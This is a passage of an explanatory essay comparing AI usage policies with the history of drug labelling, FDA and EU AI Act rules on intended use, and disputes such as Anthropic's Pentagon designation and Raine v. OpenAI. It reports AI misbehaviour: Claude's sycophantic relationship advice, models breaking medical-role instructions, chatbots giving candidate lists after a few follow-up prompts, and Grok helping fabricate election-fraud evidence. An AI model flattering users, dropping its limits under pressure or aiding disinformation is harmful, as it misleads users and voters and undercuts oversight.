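Health is the clearest case of a developer adopting a use it had observed. In OpenAI's 2025 study, questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care, together with requests for creative ideas, made up just under 10 percent of messages. But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, more than a quarter of the weekly users it had reported three months earlier.

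ChatGPT Health is a separate section of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps, so that its answers take them into account. OpenAI said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI had found a very common use, built a product for it and cited the demand in the announcement.

SKF did something similar when it marketed its tablets mainly for the lift in mood that Alles had noticed. Both companies already had a product on sale and chose which of its other uses to promote. SKF chose not to promote the tablets for studying, a popular but embarrassing use.

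The order of events differed, however. SKF seems to have announced mood as the main use of its tablets before doctors had settled on it, and its promotion probably did a good deal to make it the main use. ChatGPT users were already asking about health in enormous numbers before OpenAI built anything special for them. To show that the new product increased health use, researchers would need to compare use before and after the launch, ideally also tracking a group without access.

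Another difference is that SKF said its tablets treated mild depression, while OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was not intended for treatment at all. We also know much more about SKF's methods, because lawsuits revealed its sales, mailings and research spending. For ChatGPT Health we have mainly OpenAI's announcement and the product itself, which show that the company knew about the demand, but not how its managers weighed patients' needs, safety and revenue.

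### When "unintended" stops fitting

Anthropic has somewhat improved Claude for a use it does not market, giving advice about relationships. Its 2026 study found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people or flattered them too readily, in 25 percent of conversations about relationships. A common form was siding with the user against a partner after hearing only the user's account. The company trained newer models on artificial conversations in which people pushed back against Claude's advice. It then tested models on continuations of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things had changed between the models.

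"Unintended" is a poor description of people asking Claude about their marriages once the company has counted those conversations, found out where the advice goes wrong and trained a model to give better advice. The word may have been fair when people first started asking.

A maker can, however, prepare for a use without wanting it, as Evekeo's maker does by warning on the label about snorting the tablets. Anthropic's work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, is largely of this kind. The company expects some people in crisis to turn to Claude and wants it to direct them to proper help, but that does not mean it intends Claude as a crisis line. The training on relationship advice is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic was trying to improve the advice, not to discourage people from asking for it.

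The objection hardly applies to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI has invited people to connect their medical records and ask about them, so it can't call health questions an unintended use, though it can still say that it does not intend ChatGPT to diagnose anyone.

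## What tests and disputes show about written limits on AI

OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health was not for diagnosis, but someone with a rash can still upload a photograph and ask what the rash is. A written limit like this might change how the model answers or what people ask. Researchers have run several tests of how models answer, but they know much less about whether people ask for less because of a policy.

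### How a policy reaches the model

A developer has to build its usage policy into the product, mainly through training, because a model does not look up the policy on a website before answering. Training rewards answers that fit the policy and penalises those that don't, until the model tends to refuse requests such as one to write malicious software. Because this is only a tendency, the model will sometimes refuse a harmless request or answer a forbidden one.

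Whoever runs the product can add system instructions, text the model receives before the user's message. A shop might instruct a model to discuss only the shop's products. The shop can rewrite that text in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer.

Monitoring software, separate from the model, checks requests and answers for signs of forbidden use and can block an answer or flag the account. The developer can then warn the customer, close the account or sue under the contract. Training and monitoring are changes to the product, like the pepper in the Benzedrine inhaler, while the policy is closer to SKF's directions to sniff. Some people deliberately evade all of these safeguards, and no developer stops every one of them.

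Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The model's training still applies, but the business writes its own system instructions in place of the ones the developer uses in its app. Monitoring is also harder, because the developer may see only one business account for thousands of people. Closing that account cuts off all of them.

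Once someone downloads a model, only its training and licence still limit how they use it. They can weaken its refusals with further training, and the developer can enforce the licence only if it finds out about a breach and can reach the person responsible.

### Telling a model to stay within its medical role

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether written instructions could keep a model within a limited medical role. Under FDA guidance, software that helps doctors make decisions can count as a medical device if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or if it advises in an emergency, when nobody has time to check its reasoning. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, that they were support tools without FDA authorisation in a doctor's office. They instructed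 the models to support a professional's judgment and give no specific directives, especially in severe, urgent illness.

The researchers then asked for routine preventive advice, followed by help with one of five emergencies: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 emergency answers. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 and Llama-3 in 13. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance of what did and did not count as a device left the overall rates unchanged.

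Both models' final answers stayed within the limit on preventive care, but four of Llama-3's answers began with the forbidden kind of advice before an apology quickly replaced the text. Separate software seems to have intervened after the model failed to follow its instructions, though Weissman and colleagues do not say so.

An emergency is a hard test of an instruction like this, because a good answer almost has to break it. If someone has stopped breathing after an overdose, the person beside them needs to hear about naloxone, which reverses opioids, and few people would want the model to withhold that. The 100 percent figure therefore shows that the instruction failed, but not that the answers were dangerous. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own sample of answers. In that sample, Llama-3 suggested aspirin for an opioid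 overdose, where it is useless, and for a stroke, where it can do harm if the cause is bleeding.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. The researchers also wrote the limit themselves, so they were not testing OpenAI's or Meta's own policy.

Another test from that period, reported in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024), used 14,300 generated questions about 143 known off-label uses of 35 medicines. Claude 3 Sonnet received each question together with the medicine's label. Software flagged 15.4 percent of the answers as containing recommendations that the label did not cover. In a check against human judgments, about 86 percent of the flagged answers did contain such recommendations, and the software caught about 80 percent of the answers that did. Correcting for both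 kinds of error gives a rate of roughly 16 percent.

That rate would be too high for ordinary questions, since every question was about a known off-label use. It may even seem low for questions chosen that way. But the model had learned about these medicines from a huge collection of text, much of it presumably by people discussing what doctors actually prescribe, and providing the label did not remove that knowledge.

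These experiments included no patients, so they cannot show whether a warning changes what people ask. A review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that general-purpose models come with statements against using them for clinical decisions, and that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions anyway. The statements may still have deterred some people. To find out, a developer could show a prominent warning to a random half of its users and compare what the two halves ask.

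### Election questions in 2026

According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Google said before the 2024 American election that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot answered. Anthropic tried a pop-up that sent people who asked Claude about voting to TurboVote, a site run by a nonpartisan group. Anthropic's reason was that it did not train Claude often enough to keep its information current.

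By the 2026 midterms, the companies had loosened their limits on election questions for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026). It also reports a study that found nearly a third of the chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. Voting is a hard subject for a model because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, points out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026).

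On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), on the news blog Bot Mutiny, summarizes the two tests behind the story. In one, the firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In October, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

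Of the seven chatbots, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible because little of a consumer app carries over to that interface. But IFPG said its internal comparison had found Claude's answers there similar to those on the website. Outsiders can't easily judge that comparison, but if it is right, the website's safeguards did little to improve accuracy. If Anthropic is right, a business that builds a voting guide on Claude gets a less reliable product than a person who uses Anthropic's own site, and may not realise it.

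NPR's own test came closer to testing a limit. Reporters asked five chatbots for help with New York races while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, refused outright, then produced "a simple, quick list" when the reporter followed up.

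OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its two lists as answers to the voter's own criteria, and that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 percent of American conversations, or one in 10,000, in one week of September. That could still be a lot of voters. OpenAI's objection to the method is partly fair, since a few prompts about races in one state cannot show how often this happens. But an undecided voter could easily ask two follow-up questions without trying to trick anybody.

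Chatbots from companies with published policies did not reliably behave better than the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published policies for the midterms, while Microsoft and SpaceX had not. Yet Anthropic's Claude made more errors than Microsoft's Copilot, and both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT gave out lists of candidates, as SpaceX's Grok did.

*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a case where the wording of the rules may have mattered more. Lawrence Norden, vice president of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recounts how its researchers asked chatbots to help mass-produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok complied and remarked that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden guessed that Grok was relying on its published system instructions, which list forbidden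 activities such as helping to build a nuclear bomb but omit election disinformation. In later runs Grok complied without the remark, so the omission may have been only part of the reason.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* also describes plans to show users registration and polling place information from Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. This seems more promising than another warning, because a voter who is given the right deadline doesn't need to act on a warning.

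### Models that anyone can download

Some developers of open models have written down what their models are not for. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) started with 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, and narrowed them to 265 that discussed ethics and had distinct wording. Of those, 71 (26.8 percent) named out-of-scope uses, about 21 percent warned of malicious use, and 14 percent covered licences or other terms.

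Gao and colleagues compare these restrictions to cautions about the off-label use of medicines. About half of the out-of-scope statements concerned critical tasks. For example, the developer of a model that guesses people's personalities from their writing advised against using it for important decisions about employment, education or legal matters. The warning is sensible, but employers with many applications to screen are obvious customers for such a model. Other documents ruled out any use without a proper risk assessment but did not define what a proper assessment would be.

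The documents date from late 2023 and early 2024, so practice may have changed. The 26.8 percent is a share of only the documents that discussed ethics, so the share among all models was probably lower. The study did not measure whether people who downloaded the models followed the restrictions.

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to make ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military use and espionage, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

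Meta could do little else. It could declare the licence void and demand that the researchers delete their copy, but it could not check whether they had. It could sue, although an American judgment against a Chinese military institute would be very hard to enforce. It could hold back future models, but that would not affect the one the researchers already had. The breach became public only because the researchers published a paper about it, and a more discreet user would probably have gone unnoticed.

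The harm is uncertain. Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was, and a Meta executive pointed out that its makers had used only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is tiny by the field's standards. Within days, Meta announced an exception to its ban that let American agencies and contractors working on national security use Llama, but it could not enforce the ban in Beijing.

### What written limits are good for

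Many people who use AI would follow a reasonable rule if they knew about it. A teacher or a small business can learn from a written policy which uses the developer allows. The policy also helps the developer's teams train and monitor the model by the same rules.

A developer that closes an account can cite a rule the customer accepted, which is fairer than banning people for things it never mentioned. Business customers also get notice, so a company that builds a diagnostic app on a model whose terms forbid diagnosis can't reasonably claim surprise when the developer cuts it off.

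Written limits on AI, like the drug controls that Smart reviewed, probably work best on customers with something to lose. A hospital or a bank has a reputation to protect and lawyers who read contracts, while an anonymous user who loses an account may open another. But a large customer can openly object to a limit and use its size to get rid of it, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

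Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion.

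In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later an official ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

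The department used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge found the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018 and said it did not disagree with the California ruling under the narrower one. The department could therefore continue removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

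The department mainly worried that Anthropic might enforce its limits through the model. An official's memorandum cited the company's power to change Claude's safeguards and parameters. It also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic attributed that episode to a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not be expected to keep using an old one forever. The legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does", so the company's good intentions did not help its case.

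This is good evidence that the department took the written limits seriously. If it had thought them meaningless, it could have left them in the contract and ignored them. It was worried that Anthropic could enforce them through its control of the model, which Meta could no longer do once the Chinese researchers had their own copy of Llama. No public evidence shows whether the prohibitions ever prevented an autonomous attack or a surveillance programme. Anthropic did lose a large customer over them, and that customer can still buy from a developer that accepts its terms.

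Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, other developers have a strong reason to drop limits the government dislikes before anyone tests whether those limits work.

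Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

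## What laws and courts make of a declared use

The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic looked at what the company did with its model and gave little weight to the company's good intentions. American drug and device law has treated makers much the same way for decades. A label is evidence of a product's intended use, but officials and juries may disbelieve it.

### Why a label does not settle intent

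The FDA can regulate something as a drug or a medical device only if somebody intends it for a medical purpose or to affect the body. It can't regulate industrial silicone, for example, until someone offers to inject it into people to enlarge their breasts or buttocks. Sellers therefore have a good reason to hide their intent, since a product sold as incense needs no approval.

The FDA deals with this through two almost identical rules, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. The device rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people say and how they design and distribute the product, without having to prove what a manager privately wanted. They can also consider a maker's knowledge that its product is used for a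 purpose "for which it is neither labeled nor advertised".

When the FDA amended both rules in 2021, it defended this approach with a long list of cases in the Federal Register (*Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”*, 2021). In one, sellers had labelled their products as incense and "not for drug use", but a court concluded from the overall circumstances that the sellers intended them as cocaine substitutes. In another, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert. The judge thought the missing label might even strengthen the government's case, because buyers and sellers already knew what the balloons were for.

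Disclaimers have not protected sellers either. The FDA describes a website that sold steroids and the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only". The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and the jury convicted the seller on all 23 counts.

A product's design can contradict its label too. The FDA gives the example of a stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel or duct open, whose maker names one use but sizes it for another. If a maker includes a medical function in its software but locks it, the FDA may leave that function out of its review, and the maker must get any necessary clearance before unlocking it. A locked function doesn't run at all, whereas a user can sometimes get past an AI model's refusal to diagnose people by asking again. A developer that trains its model to refuse may therefore have a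 weaker claim to the same treatment.

The FDA was defending its own rule, so it chose cases that the government had won, and most of the sellers in them were blatant. The principle is still somewhat uncertain. In a tobacco case in 2000, the Supreme Court's majority declined to decide whether a product's intended use depends on what its maker claims in promoting it. Four dissenting justices thought it did not, because Congress had written "intended" in the law, not "claimed". A case against a company that sells a product with thousands of lawful uses, and sincerely discourages one of them, would be much harder than one against a man selling laughing gas at a concert.

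### What doctors may do and makers may not

Doctors can prescribe off-label because the FDA regulates drugs but has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) explains. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label. Labels may also leave out children because the maker tested the drug only in adults, and a doctor treating a sick child can't wait for another trial.

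GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2008), from the auditing office of the US Congress, states that companies may not promote drugs for the off-label uses that doctors are free to prescribe. A doctor who prescribes off-label has examined the patient and could lose their licence, while a company profits from every extra use and never meets the patient. The limit also gives companies a reason to run trials, since few would pay to study other uses if approval for one let them advertise them all.

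The modern rule is meant to cover cases like SKF's 1937 letter to doctors about Benzedrine and mood. Today that letter would be strong evidence of an intended use, whatever the label listed.

Cases in which a maker knows about an unapproved use but does not promote it are harder. The older version of the rules had a sentence about makers who knew that buyers would use a product for other purposes, and companies feared that knowledge alone could oblige them to write new labelling. The FDA removed the sentence in 2021, according to *FDA clarifies evidence and knowledge requirements in intended use final rule*, by Reed Smith, a law firm that advises drug companies. Under the current rules, a firm does not intend an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its product that way.

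Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022), from an advocacy group that wants the rules read narrowly, concedes that the FDA may still consider a company's knowledge of an unapproved use alongside other evidence. But the agency has tried not to punish companies for being careful. If a firm sends doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat the warnings as a sign that the firm wants that use. In January 2025 it also issued guidance on sending doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* reports that the agency does not intend to treat such a message, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use.

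The 2021 protection does little for the makers of general chatbots. It covers products that the FDA already allows on the market for some medical use, and it concerns what health care providers do with them. ChatGPT has no such approved use, and most of the people who ask it about a rash are not doctors. The FDA could therefore cite OpenAI's own figures on health questions as evidence of ChatGPT's intended use. Those figures would probably not be enough by themselves to show that the use is medical. Many of the questions must be about diet or sleep, and a bookshop does not become a seller of medical devices because it knows that customers consult its medical books.

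### The FDA and health chatbots

American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. So an app that helps people relax before bed may escape regulation, but it becomes a device if its maker says it treats insomnia. Congress also excluded some software that supports health professionals' decisions. Weissman and colleagues tried to keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 within that category.

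In January 2026 the FDA somewhat loosened its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software. For example, the agency now generally lets decision-support software give a doctor a single recommendation if only one makes medical sense and the software meets the other conditions. That change does little for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because the decision-support exclusion covers only software for health professionals.

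The FDA had addressed chatbots more directly on November 6, 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The briefing paper, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed, and the agency acknowledges in the briefing that people may not know the difference.

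According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair opened by excluding "broadly available generative AI tools" and limiting discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness. This kept the meeting manageable but left out the chatbots most people use. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association pointed to the resulting gap, in which companies market a product for one purpose and people use it for mental health.

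The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical case of indication drift, in which a device's uses expand step by step. The device starts as a chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression. In the next version, people who already have a diagnosis can buy it without a prescription. It then diagnoses depression itself, with no doctor involved, and finally diagnoses and treats several conditions that involve sadness.

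Members thought the prescription version could widen access to care if the maker tested it properly and monitored it after release. They would consider over-the-counter sales only for mild cases. They were much more worried about a chatbot that made its own diagnoses, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal patients, which they thought current AI could not do reliably. They worried most about a chatbot that treated several conditions. They also wanted monitoring to prevent "uncontrolled scope creep".

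A general chatbot already does an informal version of the last step, since anyone can describe their symptoms to it and ask what is wrong and what to do. It never went through the earlier steps, because nobody had to apply for each new use.

### The case for and against treating them as devices

Several speakers at the meeting wanted the FDA to go further. Sneha Dave, who runs a group for young people with chronic illness, asked it to regulate AI companions as medical devices, because teenagers rely on them for mental health support without evidence that they are safe. Two university researchers said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and that their tests had found unsafe answers to people with delusions or suicidal thoughts. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that the line between wellness and medicine is flawed, because a person with mild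 problems can quickly end up in a crisis.

Zuckerman's argument is a serious problem for any system based on intended use. A company can honestly design an app for everyday stress, but a user's condition can change while the app stays the same. Regulators would then have to judge the app partly by who is likely to use it.

Developers of these products also made a reasonable case. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health app called Ash, argued that people are turning to AI because they cannot get care, and that well-designed wellness tools can help them at low risk under the existing rules. The company repeatedly tells users that Ash cannot diagnose them. Smaller firms complained that FDA review is slow and costly. If review is too expensive, companies may drop a careful medical product and sell a vague wellness one instead, or users may stay with a general chatbot that wasn't designed for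 mental health care.

A representative of the American Psychiatric Association questioned Slingshot's reliance on disclosures, noting that people often ignore frequent alerts. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, thought reminders alone could not stop people from trusting a machine too much, and suggested that regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. These were opinions, not experimental results, but they fit the poor record of written limits on Benzedrine.

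The most useful evidence came from Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Early versions, trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or useless answers. The team then had experts write the training material by hand, and a randomised trial found strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Staff reviewed every message and stepped in when necessary, so the trial did not test the chatbot unsupervised, but it does show that developers can test a therapy chatbot much as they would a drug. Yet Jacobson opposed approving such tools for one diagnosis at a time, because patients often have several conditions.

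Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that device status could also let companies use FDA authorisation as a defence when patients sue them.

There is also a practical difficulty, because hundreds of medical products may run on the same general model. The FDA's August 2026 request for comment includes a proposed file for foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on. The agency already lets suppliers of device parts file confidential details once, so that each device maker can refer to them. A similar arrangement could spare a small company from documenting a model it did not train and cannot inspect. But it would work only if the file were kept current, since a developer may replace a version of the model within months. Even a current file would not show that any particular product was safe for patients.

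The FDA's practice of regulating software one function at a time is probably the best approach to general-purpose models. Reviewing everything ChatGPT can do would be nearly impossible, while ChatGPT Health is much better defined. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis would count in its favour, but the FDA could also look at how the company advertises the product and how the product responds to a worrying blood test.

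### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in everything the provider says about it, from technical documentation to advertising. The provider is the body that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer is a body that uses it under its own authority. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

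A system's intended purpose largely decides whether the Act classes it as "high-risk", a category that covers uses such as screening job applicants or judging who gets a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse when assessing those risks, but foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

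This is simple enough for a narrow product. A program that ranks CVs is high-risk, while a spam filter is not, even if an employer finds a way to run job applications through it. It is much less clear for a general-purpose assistant, because it can do both tasks and its provider may have mentioned neither.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) starts from how the provider presents the product. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. "Merely asserting" in the terms that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning promote them.

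A company might sell an office assistant to businesses in the EU under terms of service that forbid using it to make hiring decisions, while a video on its website shows a personnel manager uploading 200 CVs and asking for the ten best candidates. Article 3(12) counts sales materials as well as instructions, and under paragraph 12 the video overrides the exclusion in the terms, even if the company argues that the terms are the binding document and the video is only an illustration. Hiring becomes part of the intended purpose, so the assistant is high-risk and the company has a provider's duties.

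If the company deleted the video and the line in its terms, and advertised the assistant for "any office task", it would be no better off under the draft. It would have presented the product as broadly applicable without excluding any use, and an assistant that can read documents can obviously read CVs.

To stay out of the high-risk category, the company would have to clearly exclude hiring in all its materials and show only other uses. The company would also be wise to train the assistant to decline to rank candidates, although paragraph 12, which concerns how the provider describes the system, does not require this. If an employer then used the assistant to choose staff anyway, that use would fall outside the intended purpose.

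The Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, but under paragraph 12 of the draft, a foreseeable use of a general product can fall within that purpose if the provider never ruled it out. To avoid this, American usage policies would need to exclude high-risk uses specifically and match the advertising.

### When the user sets the purpose

The Act can also be read to mean that the person who uses a general tool decides what it is for. A company that makes kitchen knives does not intend everything people do with them. On this reading, an employer who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants has created a hiring system and should be responsible for it.

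Article 25(1) gives this view some support. It transfers a provider's obligations to anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The last of these expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Article 3(12) also helps, because it refers to uses the provider has "specified", and a provider that has never mentioned hiring could say it has not specified that use.

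The two readings would give the same work to very different people. If the employer becomes the provider, a firm with twelve staff might have to document a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The developer knows far more about the model and can change it, but does not know that this employer is hiring a warehouse manager, or whether anybody checks the assistant's list before the rejection letters go out.

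The draft partly accepts that users can set the purpose, repeating Article 25(1) and applying it where someone changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk before. But under paragraph 12, a general assistant with no consistent exclusions was high-risk all along, so the employer has not changed anything and the developer remains responsible as provider. The Commission's reading better suits a product that a company sells for everything, since the company earns money from that breadth. It is harder on a developer that honestly does not know which uses customers will find, and it may lead to long lists of exclusions that nobody reads.

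None of this is settled law. The European Commission published the guidelines for consultation on May 19, 2026 and still presents them as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The company with the CV video also has some time, because the draft confirms that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws, the date has moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

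### Adam Raine's case

American courts have had to consider declared uses in a case about a teenager's suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), he started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that it later encouraged his suicide. If their account is right, his use of the same chat interface shifted within a few months from schoolwork to something OpenAI's rules forbid.

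OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company listed "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use", along with misuse and unauthorised use, among the possible causes of Adam Raine's death. OpenAI relied on its terms, which forbid people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm. It also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

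Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted in Claims Journal (2025), he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI may have pleaded "unforeseeable use" only as a precaution. A defendant in California can lose a defence by leaving it out of its answer, so lawyers tend to include every defence they might need. Still, OpenAI will find this one difficult. A company forbids self-harm in its terms only if it expects that somebody may try it. And if ChatGPT did direct Adam to help more than 100 times, OpenAI had evidently prepared it for users in his condition. Those replies may help the company show that it took care, but they also make his use look more foreseeable.

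The family would need to show what OpenAI knew or should have known before Adam died. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning six months after his death, so the estimate is weaker evidence on this point than it seems.

### How product liability treats misuse

Product liability law holds makers responsible for injuries that defective products cause, including injuries from uses the maker did not intend but should have expected. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker sold it for sitting.

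In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable but careless, a jury may reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame. A warning can help the maker, but it does not always excuse a dangerous design that the maker could have made safer at reasonable cost.

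The Pfeiffer Company would have had trouble with this test, because once it had added a deterrent to its Valo inhaler, it could hardly have argued that misuse was unforeseeable. But foreseeing a misuse does not make a maker liable for it, so the test need not punish companies for taking precautions. A company that expected misuse and took sensible steps is in a better position than one that expected it and did nothing.

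The Raine family still has to persuade a court that ChatGPT counts as a product, that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this helped to cause Adam's death. They also claim negligence, which depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care and can apply even if ChatGPT is not a product.

OpenAI's terms may count for less here than in a business dispute, because Adam was a minor and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The terms can still be evidence of what OpenAI told its users, but a jury may not think that a rule on a web page was much of a precaution for a 16-year-old in distress.

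No one had reported a verdict in the case by October 2026. In late January, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered it coordinated with about a dozen similar suits, although one of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Murphy found that the cases raise common questions but did not decide whether the allegations are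 true.

### Character.AI and the meaning of "product"

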